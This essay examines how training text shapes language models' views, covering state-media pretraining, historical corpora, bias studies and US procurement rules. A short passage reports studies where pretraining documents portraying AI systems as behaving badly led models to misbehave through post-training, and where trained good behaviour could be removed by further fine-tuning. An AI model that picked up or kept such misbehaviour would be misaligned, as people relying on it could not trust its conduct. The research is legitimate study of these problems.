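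One way to avoid questionnaires is to measure how well a model predicts text. *Small edits, large models* (2026), a study of animal-welfare advocacy on Wikipedia, reports a model's perplexity, which is $e^L$, where $L$ is the loss that pretraining minimizes. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step. After training on animal-welfare content, a model's perplexity on such text fell from 11.9 to 8.4, while a copy trained on other content scored 12.4. The training clearly improved the model's predictions, but a model may get better at predicting text without adopting the values expressed in it.

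Feng and colleagues have a better but less cited measure. They trained their partisan copies of RoBERTa to detect hate speech, using the same examples and settings for each. On hate speech against Black people, the copy trained on left-leaning Reddit scored 89.8 out of 100 and the copy trained on right-leaning Reddit scored 88.0. On hate speech against white people, the scores were 85.1 and 86.9. The differences are under two points, and a moderator using either model would have no reason to suspect a political slant. But they are differences in how the models performed a task, and they appeared even though the hateful posts had been removed from the Reddit text.

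### Text written by a state

A government shapes the written record most directly when it tells newspapers what to print. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues traced Chinese state media into training text and then into models' answers. They found that 3.1 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public multilingual web corpus, matched text from state-coordinated media. That is only 1.64% of the corpus's Chinese documents, but about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24% in some cases. The higher figure matters more because a model's answers about a Chinese leader depend mainly on what it learned from text about Chinese leaders.

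The researchers then continued the pretraining of Llama 2, an American model from 2023, on three kinds of Chinese text: state-scripted articles, other articles from state-controlled outlets, and general web text from CulturaX. They asked each copy about China's leaders, institutions and politics, and compared its answers with those of the unmodified Llama 2. *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, a page on the project's website, reports that a copy trained on 6,400 scripted documents gave the more pro-government answer in roughly 80% of comparisons. If the text had made no difference, the figure would have been 50%.

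General Chinese web text also made the answers more favourable, though less so than scripted articles did, so some of the 80% is an effect of Chinese text in general. The general text isn't a neutral control, because it also contains state media and people who write online in China have reason to be careful. The 80% measures how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much, so a copy whose answers all became only slightly more favourable would score 100%.

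Even so, this experiment is the best evidence in the dispute that text written to serve a ruler can change what a model says. The researchers did the training themselves, on copies of an American model, so China's rules for chatbots, the subject of *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, can't explain the change. The effect also spread to languages other than Chinese, most strongly to those with similar writing systems, such as Japanese.

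The team's evidence about commercial models is less direct. Given the first half of distinctive phrases from state media, these models completed 3% to 10% of them, at least as often as ordinary web phrases. Nine people, not told which answer was which, judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China than the English one in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models' answers in the local language were also more favourable to the government where the press was less free. Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, repeated the work on newer models and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and this favourability. He also found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China of nine models in both English and Chinese. Its training text or Chinese law could explain this.

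The comparison between countries uses English text as its baseline, so it can't detect any slant in English text itself, such as one towards free markets. The finding that countries with a free press differ little from English may mean that their text is free of any ruling group's influence, or that it shares the outlook of English text.

In Rediff's *AI Chatbots Learn From State-Controlled Media* (2026), Waight draws the broader lesson that AI learns from information environments "already shaped by institutions and power". Hendrix (2026), in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, quotes the researchers' worry that models separate opinions from their sources and so make government text look objective. But the Chinese government has censors, and Gramsci's theory is mostly about what editors print without being ordered to. Researchers could run this experiment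 because state-scripted articles are easy to separate from other text, which is harder to do with articles that take private landlords for granted because nobody labels them.

### Old text

Models trained only on old text make it possible to see a society's common sense from outside, where it is easier to notice. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model trained from scratch on 54 billion tokens of English written between 1700 and 1913. Nearly 98% of the text came from books in Harvard's libraries. Few miners or housemaids wrote books that Harvard kept, so it is fair for the researchers to say that the model reflects "one possible 1913 worldview".

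The work of Luo and colleagues also shows how easily post-training could spoil such an experiment. A 1913 model taught to answer questions with examples written by a modern chatbot will learn modern attitudes along with the format. They therefore took their example answers from texts of the period and allowed only words that appeared in the source passage, plus a short list of common ones such as "the" and "thou". They checked carefully whether the model knew about later events, but did not systematically check its social values. They warn that values from after 1913 may have leaked in undetected, because finding them requires eliciting particular answers and judging each one.

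For *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), Szymon Kocur, an independent researcher in Warsaw, collected 3.1 billion words of Polish from 1800 to 1918, mostly from periodicals, and trained three small models on them for about $104. The models interpret modern questions in the terms of their period. Asked when the Berlin Wall fell, the largest one answered 1896 and described a collapsing building that killed a crown prince. Asked when Poland joined the European Union, it answered 1669 and treated the union as a dynastic one.

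Kocur also gave two of the models the phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", a common newspaper heading of the time. The smaller model continued with a stock antisemitic figure, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger one wrote what looked like a sober demographic analysis but invented the numbers, with 700,000 foreign Jews in one line and 82,000 in the whole province a few lines away. The second answer is more worrying because a reader who would recognise the tavern-keeper as a slur might believe the statistics.

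A prompt like that makes prejudiced output more likely, so Kocur also tried 2,577 openings that mentioned no group. The larger model named a national, ethnic or religious group in 12.4% of its continuations. He read 32 of these 320 passages and judged 3 to be prejudiced, which would be a little over 1% of all the continuations. Because he read so few, the upper end of the margin of error is seven times the lower end. Having language models judge the passages doesn't solve the problem, because five modern models that judged a similar set gave rates of prejudice that differed by a factor of 6.3. The same count for a modern Polish model would also help show how much of the prejudice comes from the old text.

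*Lüshi-1840* (2026), a model trained on Classical Chinese up to 1840, likewise reproduces its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social hierarchy, according to its developers. It would be very surprising if any of these models had expressed support for equal rights. It is harder to say how large the effect is when two corpora are less than 150 years apart.

A closer comparison is now possible. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that the makers of talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on text from before 1931, also released a model with the same architecture and training budget that was trained on modern web text. Anyone could ask both models why people are poor and compare the answers. Differences in the answers might not come from outlook alone, because the two corpora would also differ in subject and style, and the older one would contain scanning errors. *Chronologic*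 (2026) cautions historians that a model of old texts may not be a model of how their writers thought. This matters less for the critics of language models, because their complaint is about the texts.

### Moving a model against its text

Zuckerman thinks that any values a model gets from its training text are very hard to remove afterwards, and his example is Grok. When a user asked Grok what the most pressing problem for humanity was, it answered misinformation. Musk objected, and Grok then answered low fertility rates, one of Musk's preoccupations. Zuckerman writes that it is "safe to assume" that xAI's engineers have tried everything, including training Grok on the collected works of Ayn Rand, and that they rewrite the system prompt because nothing else works.

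Zuckerman cites nobody at xAI for this, and there are simpler explanations. A programmer can change a system prompt in minutes, while retraining takes much longer, so an impatient owner would use the prompt even if retraining worked. We also hear about the answers that embarrass Musk because people share those. In *PoliticsBench*'s role-playing scenarios, Grok was the only one of eight models whose score fell outside the range of the others, so xAI may have had more success than Zuckerman allows.

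Many of his examples are also questions of fact. Training a model to deny that Musk spreads misinformation, or that people are warming the climate, could make it less reliable about other things, and xAI has to compete with companies whose models don't have this problem. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is unable to change its model's views or unwilling to make the model less reliable. Tax policy would be a better test, since a model can favour lower taxes without getting any facts wrong.

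Other experiments show that later training can change a model's viewpoint. Rozado's fine-tuning changed a model's politics, and training on 6,400 documents changed Llama 2's answers about China. xAI could also train its model on more examples or text, as the researchers did in both cases. Musk seems to agree with the critics that the problem is in the training text. In June 2025 he said that xAI would use Grok to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" and then retrain on the result.

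*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* is better evidence than Grok for Zuckerman's view that values learned from a corpus are hard to change. It tested whether training on more comparisons of answers would remove the values that reward models get from their base models. More comparisons reduced the difference between models built on Llama and on Gemma, while the source of the comparisons mattered little. But the base model could still have a substantial influence even after training on a very large number of comparisons, and the paper looked at only two kinds of value.

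*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes an experiment by Tice and colleagues that supports the same conclusion. They included documents in pretraining that described AI systems as behaving either well or badly. The resulting models behaved accordingly on a variety of measures, and the difference lasted through post-training. *Teach reality, not ethics* (2026), whose researchers also try to instil values through further pretraining, argues that values added in post-training are shallow. It cites findings that much of a model's trained good behaviour depends on the first few tokens of an answer, and that further training on harmless examples can remove it.

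Together, these results suggest that a model's training text gives it an initial viewpoint that later training can change, at some cost and perhaps not completely. This is much weaker than the claim that even a billionaire can't change it. Still, if a developer does nothing about a viewpoint, the model will probably keep it.

### Corpora built on purpose

People who dislike the views models learn from the web could build a different corpus. The Stochastic Parrots paper recommended choosing training text deliberately and documenting it. Zuckerman also credits an earlier paper, *Lessons from Archives* (2020) by Timnit Gebru and the archivist Eun Seo Jo, with making the case for carefully curated collections. Archives usually have a written policy on what they collect, so people who think something is missing can challenge that policy. Neither paper involved training a model, so neither could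 show how such a corpus would affect a model's views.

So far, documenting training text has produced clearer results than curating it. Ceron and colleagues could compare OLMo 3's stances with the text used at every stage of its training only because the model's developers had published all of that text.

Te Hiku Media's Māori project is an impressive example of a community building its own data. Keoni Mahelona, a technologist at the broadcaster, explained machine learning to gatherings of elders and got their consent before collecting anything. A contest between canoe-racing teams to record the most phrases helped produce 200,000 labelled snippets of speech. According to Zuckerman, the resulting program transcribes Māori with 92% accuracy, and the project also supports an app that lets learners check their pronunciation against the voices of elders. But a transcription program writes down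 what someone else has said and has no viewpoint to measure, so its accuracy doesn't show whether a Māori corpus would give a model Māori values.

Zuckerman praises Apertus for its transparency and its attention to Romansh and Swiss German, but his evidence is that 40% of its training text is not in English, which describes the text's languages rather than its views. A Romansh translation of an American business column adds to the 40% without adding a new view of business. In the state-media study, Llama 2 became more favourable to the Chinese government after training on ordinary Chinese web text. Adding languages may therefore bring in other countries' hegemonic views as well as the voices those countries leave out. To find out which views Apertus has learned, someone would have to ask it about wages and governments in several languages and compare its answers with those of a similar model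 trained mostly on English.

Curators also have positions, and every corpus reflects one. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), for example, describes a corpus meant to represent languages more fairly, from which the developers filtered Russian state propaganda. They point to domains that a Latvian media regulator has blocked and to a 2023 Russian law that in effect criminalizes public disagreement with the state about LGBT rights. They argue that Russian web text on that subject reflects what the law allows people to say rather than what Russians think.

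The filter applies James Scott's argument about the public transcript. A supporter of the Russian government would draw up a different list, and a critic could reasonably ask why the developers filtered one state's media this way. But the developers have published their reasons, so people can dispute them, which they couldn't do if the filter were secret. To test whether the filter changed the model's opinions, the developers could train a second copy with the propaganda left in and compare the two.

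The other common objection, that small corpora make weak models, is largely true. Kocur uses a rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, by which a million words can support a model of about a hundred thousand parameters. Te Hiku's 300 hours of speech might come to 2.7 million words at 150 words a minute, enough for about 270,000 parameters. TypewriterLM has nearly 27,000 times as many, and even it is weak by modern standards. It got 43.3% right on a set of easy school science questions, while Qwen3-4B, a smaller modern model, got 77.4%.

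But some of that weakness comes from the tests. In HellaSwag, a model has to choose the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, and the text comes from the modern web. Luo and colleagues removed the scenes that depended on modern life, then had a chatbot rewrite some of the rest in older English, changing baking cookies to baking biscuits at the hearth, for example.

| Model | Training text | Score in modern English | Score in older English |
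|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Modern | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | Modern | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| Talkie | Before 1931 | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 36.2% | 40.0% |

The modern models scored lower and TypewriterLM scored higher, which narrowed its gap with Qwen3-4B from 30 points to 14. A test written in the language of one corpus favours models trained on similar text. A community that builds its own model should therefore expect the usual tests to understate the model's ability, and expect to have to write tests of its own.

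Zuckerman hopes that small models built by language communities could work alongside large commercial ones. Feng and colleagues tried something similar when they combined their partisan models to detect hate speech. On one dataset, the combination scored 90.2, compared with 88.8 for the best single model. But combining models often helps even when they share a political leaning, so a fair test would compare this mixture with an equal number of models that all lean the same way.

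A community with little text can also continue training an existing model, as Waight and colleagues did with Llama 2. Many small broadcasters and newspapers could supply as many documents as that study needed. The resulting model would be much more fluent than one trained on those documents alone, but it would still contain everything the original model had learned from the web. A Māori organisation that did this would need to check the model's answers to questions such as who ought to own land, as well as its grammar.

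## Which viewpoint is the dominant one

People who agree that language models carry a dominant viewpoint disagree about which one it is. Bender and colleagues say that racist, misogynistic and ageist views are more common in the training text than among the public. Some psychologists and writers on colonialism think the dominant viewpoint is Western. Marxists think it is a common sense that takes capitalism for granted, and American conservatives think it is the progressive outlook of journalists, academics and Wikipedia editors. Each answer implies something different about what a model will say, so researchers can test them separately.

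### Open and covert prejudice

If racist and misogynistic views are overrepresented in the training text, a model that copied that text should voice them more often than the public does. Finished chatbots rarely voice them. Post-training may have removed views the model learned from the corpus, so Bender and colleagues may still be right about the corpus, but open prejudice is not the viewpoint most users encounter.

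Language models may hold prejudices that direct questions don't reveal. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Valentin Hofmann and colleagues showed models short texts in African American English and standard American English, then asked what job the writer had or whether a court should convict the writer of a crime. The prompts didn't mention race or give any other evidence. The models convicted 68.7% of the writers of African American English and 62.1% of the others. When the researchers asked directly about Black people, the newer models gave mostly positive descriptions.

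Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues found a similar split in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025). They gave eight models two names, such as Julia and Ben, and asked them to write one of the names beside each word on a list. The models tended to follow stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. Zuckerman reports that a model asked for a sentence about a woman is three to six times as likely to make her a nurse or a teacher as to give her a stereotypically male job.

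Not all such results favour the groups that Bender and colleagues call privileged. In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions* (2025), David Rozado had 22 models choose between pairs of CVs, then swapped the male and female names and asked again. The models chose the candidate with the female name 56.9% of the time. So models judge people by stereotypes, but which group benefits depends on the task. These stereotypes resemble Gramsci's common sense more than slurs do, because someone who asks for help with a shortlist has no reason to notice them.

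### Western by world standards

If models are WEIRD, their answers should resemble those of people in rich Western countries, and resemble other people's less as the cultural distance grows. Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Which Humans?* using the World Values Survey, which covers subjects such as religion, family, trust and politics. They collected 1,000 answers to each question from OpenAI's GPT and compared the results on 262 variables with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations.

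GPT's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States and Uruguay, and least similar to those of people in countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. Across the 49 nations with data on cultural distance from the United States, GPT's answers were less similar to those of people in more culturally distant nations (r = −0.70). Similarity correlated even more strongly with GDP per head (r = 0.85), so "rich" may describe GPT's answers better than "Western".

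Atari and colleagues also gave GPT tests that don't ask for opinions. Given the words "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", WEIRD people tend to pair hair with beard because both belong to the same category, while people elsewhere more often pair hair with shampoo because shampoo goes on hair. GPT's pairings were most like those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. The researchers summarise their explanation as "WEIRD in, WEIRD out". They didn't examine any training text, and GPT had been through post-training, so the study supports its description of GPT's output much better than its explanation.

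Decolonial writers link the same skew to colonialism. In *Decolonial AI* (2020), Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac argue that colonial power relations persist in how people develop AI, for example when companies try out systems in countries with weaker legal protection. Their paper is about AI in general, but it suggests that a chatbot will describe formerly colonised people as outsiders see them, which is also Zuckerman's worry. Researchers could test this by comparing a model's descriptions of Jakarta, for example, with those written by residents and by foreigners.

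In one simple test, ChatGPT defaulted to the culture of English-speaking countries, not of the West as a whole, which neither account quite predicts. *Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving* (Wang, Jiao et al., 2023) asked ChatGPT in 11 languages to list ten public holidays, ten songs, ten heroes and so on, and counted how many of each ten belonged to the culture of the language. English averaged 7.3 out of ten and the other languages 1.4. A request in Chinese for public holidays returned Thanksgiving and St Patrick's Day. German scored only 0.9, the same as Arabic, and French 1.9, although Germany and France are Western and both had colonies.

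The same researchers found that ChatGPT's answers to value questions in languages other than English were about four times as far from local people's views as from English speakers' views. The typical English speaker disagreed that homosexuality is never justifiable, and the typical Arabic speaker agreed. ChatGPT strongly disagreed in both languages, a more liberal answer than the typical English speaker's.

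These studies tested models that companies have since replaced, but newer work mostly agrees with them. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) compared a multilingual model's moral judgements with two large values surveys. The judgements varied with the language of the question, but they still matched opinion in WEIRD countries best. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) tested three families of models in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese, and found no consistent link between how well a model handled a language and how well it matched the speakers' values.

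The strongest dissent comes from Julien Boelaert and colleagues, who argue in *Machine Bias* (2025) that models don't share the outlook of any social group. They found that a model's answers to poll questions varied too little, and that the direction of its error changed unpredictably between topics. Atari and colleagues similarly found that GPT was an outlier among all the nations on some dimensions. A model can resemble WEIRD countries more than any others and still be unlike anyone who lives in them. This is a problem for all four answers, since each depends on the model's viewpoint belonging to somebody.

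### Whether models take ownership for granted

If the Marxist answer is right, models will take private ownership, wages and markets for granted, whatever views they express on tax rates. At first sight, the evidence contradicts this. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, most of the larger post-trained models came out economically left-wing as well as socially liberal, although the paper warns that this doesn't prove every model has a stable ideology. An early version of ChatGPT also refused to write a speech praising fascism for an essayist in City Journal, a conservative magazine, but then wrote one praising communism.

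Neither result is decisive. A model that writes a communist speech on request may never mention common ownership to a tenant who only asks why her rent has gone up. An economic score combines a few questions about ownership with others about taxes and regulation, on which capitalist parties disagree. The Political Compass asks whether land should be bought and sold. Researchers who use it already have each model's answer, but they usually report only the total. The World Values Survey asks whether private or government ownership of business should increase. Someone could test much of the Marxist answer by going back to old data and reporting these questions separately.

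### The progressive professions

Conservative critics say that the people who write and edit the most influential text lean left, and that models learn this lean from them. *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?* (Rozado, 2024) looked for it in English Wikipedia, which most developers use as training text. Rozado took 1,628 politically charged terms, mainly the names of politicians and judges, and measured whether they appeared in positive, neutral or negative passages. National Review quotes his conclusion that articles link right-of-centre public figures with "somewhat more negative sentiment". According to the Manhattan Institute (2024), the conservative think tank that published the study, Wikipedia also associated left-leaning terms with joy more often.

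A difference in sentiment could come from what politicians did as well as from who wrote about them. An article about a politician who went to prison will contain more unpleasant words than one about a politician who didn't, even if both articles are fair. Comparing articles about similar scandals in both parties would help separate the two causes. Rozado acknowledges in City Journal that he found no significant difference for British MPs, and only a "slight similarity" between Wikipedia's associations and those in an OpenAI model. Both sets of associations could also have come from newspapers, which Wikipedia cites and models learn from.

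There is plenty of evidence that the models themselves lean left. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) lists several studies that found this. In one, 76% of 43 models preferred the Democrats in the 2024 presidential race. In another, every model scored left of centre on 2,500 political statements, with Claude Opus 4 closest to neutral. *Grokipedia*, an article from Trinity College Dublin, describes what looks like the same test but reports that Grok was the most neutral. In *PoliticsBench*, Grok's average score was slightly conservative, but its scores varied so much between scenarios that the average could easily be due to chance.

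The lean is less uniform when models do ordinary work such as summarising news. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) asked four models for neutral summaries of 1,018 political news events, then checked whether the summaries read more like left-leaning or right-leaning coverage. GPT's summaries leaned slightly left, while Gemini's leaned right. Yet Buyl and colleagues had found Gemini more favourable than Grok to people associated with progressive causes. A model can evidently describe such people favourably and still write news summaries that lean right, so "left-leaning" describes how models answer certain questions, not everything they write.

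Elon Musk's response was Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia that xAI launched in October 2025. According to Trinity College Dublin's article, Wikipedia is biased but self-correcting, and an AI encyclopedia will inherit the biases of its training text, including Wikipedia's. Gramsci might have called Grokipedia a move in a war of position, since it is meant to influence what people accept as general knowledge.

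### The US government's version

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). It describes diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as one of the "most pervasive and destructive" ideologies in AI. The concepts it counts as part of DEI include critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism. Its leading example is a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders in pictures, as Google's Gemini did in 2024.

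The order doesn't restrict private customers, but it allows federal agencies to buy only models that follow two principles. Models must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and they must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not "intentionally encode" partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. A model that picked up its politics from Wikipedia would not obviously break that rule, because its developer may not have intended the result. The order mainly objects to what companies do, whereas Rozado studied the text of Wikipedia.

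Its two principles can also conflict. Whether American institutions systematically disadvantage Black people is partly a factual question, and social scientists have studied it with experiments and records. If a user asks, the first principle requires the model to report the evidence, while the second treats the concept as part of a dogma.

Officials have since made the rules vaguer. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) repeats the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". It gave agencies until March 2026 to add the principles to their purchasing policies, and suggested they could ask suppliers for the results of bias tests, such as paired political prompts. The Department of Energy (2026) explained the principles in a letter that May.

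The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, wrote three versions of a contract clause. The March draft named DEI as a forbidden dogma, as Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) explain in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. The June draft dropped the name but was stricter, and it listed the choice of training data among the ways that someone might slant a model, which would have brought the corpus under the rules. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) reports that the agency issued the final clause on 28 September, to take effect on 19 October. The final clause requires contractors only to make "reasonable efforts" to have their models prioritise accuracy and objectivity.

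However, the government kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content", according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected in FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’* that people disagree about what counts as ideological. A later administration could apply the phrase to unprompted praise of free markets. Whoever uses "ideological" has to decide which viewpoint it refers to, a weakness the word shares with "hegemonic" in the Stochastic Parrots paper.

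### Gramsci's argument with a different ruling group

Much of the conservative argument, like the Gramscian one, holds that a group's influence over what people write and publish shapes the outlook that models present as neutral knowledge. The conservative version identifies that group as progressive professionals, where Marxists name the owners of capital. Parts of the right have long admired Gramsci's analysis. In 1981 GRECE, a French right-wing think tank, held a conference calling for a "Gramscism of the right".

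The two differ on why a group's ideas dominate. Since journalists and Wikipedia editors own very little, Gramsci would probably have classed them as intellectuals who organise consent for the ruling class. A Marxist can therefore accept all of Rozado's measurements and still say that the group he identified serves the ruling class without belonging to it.

They can also differ about consent. The first City Journal essay says that chatbots "won't necessarily indoctrinate people", but that people will use them to learn which opinions are safe to express. It cites research on Chinese propaganda by the political scientist Haifeng Huang, which found that people who knew more of the official messages were no happier with the government, but thought it stronger and were less willing to dissent. In this account people comply out of fear, so it is closer to James Scott's public transcript than to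 Gramsci's hegemony. The essay also cites a survey in which 44% of Americans with graduate degrees said they censored their political opinions, compared with 25% of those with no more than a high school diploma. That is hard to reconcile with the view that the highly educated are in charge, though they may be afraid of each other.

### Which answers can be true together

Most of the disagreement disappears once each side says what it is comparing the model with. Conservatives compare it with the average American voter, Atari and colleagues with people in 65 nations, and Marxists with the full range of ways a society could arrange ownership. The same model can give answers that are left of the average American voter's, Western by world standards, and accepting of private landlords. Zuckerman holds roughly this combination of views.

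Seemingly opposite views can both be overrepresented in the same corpus. Suppose 1% of the public holds white supremacist views, 25% holds progressive views and 74% holds neither, while the shares in a corpus are 3%, 40% and 57%. Bender and colleagues and the conservatives would both be right about that corpus, and people who hold neither view would be underrepresented. A chatbot's usual answer can't be both white supremacist and progressive, but Hofmann and colleagues found that a model can describe Black people favorably and still recommend convicting more of them.

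The critics' remedies are harder to combine than their descriptions. Suppose that, on a 0 to 10 scale of acceptance of homosexuality, the world averages 4, Americans 6 and a model 9. Moving the model to 6 would satisfy a conservative who wants it to match American opinion, and would also bring it closer to the world average. Bender and colleagues would see it as a step backwards. In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) found a similar tension when they compared five models with the World Values Survey and with human rights charters. The models least aligned with WEIRD values gave more culturally varied answers. They were also slightly more likely to conflict with human rights, especially on gender, so a developer who makes a model less Western may also make it more sexist.

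The philosopher Nancy Fraser offers a way to combine the Marxist and conservative answers. In *The Old Is Dying and the New Cannot Be Born* (2019), she uses Gramsci's terms to argue that the dominant bloc in America before Trump combined diversity and women's advancement with free trade and the interests of finance. She calls this "progressive neoliberalism". If models had learned that outlook, they should be liberal about gender and friendly to markets. They are liberal about gender, but their support for regulation and a larger welfare state does not fit that outlook well.

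### Theories that fit every result

Karl Popper complained in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963) that the Marxists he knew as a young man found confirmation of their theory on every page of the newspaper. Claims about hegemony are open to the same complaint, since a Marxist can find capitalist ideology both in a model that favours low taxes and in one that favours high taxes. Conservatives can likewise explain the missing bias against British MPs by saying that Wikipedia's editors care more about American politics, which may be true, but their theory didn't predict it.

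Probability theory shows what such flexibility costs. If $H_1$ and $H_2$ are two theories and $E$ is a result, then

$$\frac{P(H_1\mid E)}{P(H_2\mid E)}=\frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H_1)}{P(E\mid H_2)}$$

so a result favours whichever theory made it more probable. Suppose that $H_1$ is a theory of hegemony that can accommodate a left-leaning or a right-leaning model equally well, and so gives each a probability of 0.5, while $H_2$, the conservative theory, gives a left-leaning model 0.9. If the model then leans left, the odds shift towards the conservatives by a factor of 1.8, even though the result is compatible with both theories. A theory that gives no result a higher probability than its rivals do can't gain support from any of them, and in that sense it doesn't explain them.

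Each of the four answers can avoid this by naming a result that would count against it.

| Viewpoint said to dominate | A result that would count against it | What researchers have found |
|---|---|---|
| Racist and misogynistic | Models treat people alike whatever race or sex a text implies | They often don't, but the favoured group varies |
| Western | Answers match local opinion in Pakistan as well as in America | They match it much less well |
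| Liberal-capitalist | Models often suggest changes in ownership to users who haven't asked about it | Nobody seems to have checked |
| Progressive | Models match the average American voter in ordinary tasks as well as on questionnaires | Left of centre on questionnaires, mixed in ordinary tasks |

"Hegemonic" therefore covers several measurable things, and a model can score high on one and low on another. None of them shows whether an outlook helps a particular group to rule, and no survey of chatbots could show that. A writer who means only "Western" or "left of the average American voter" would do better to use those words, because readers will then know how to check the claim.
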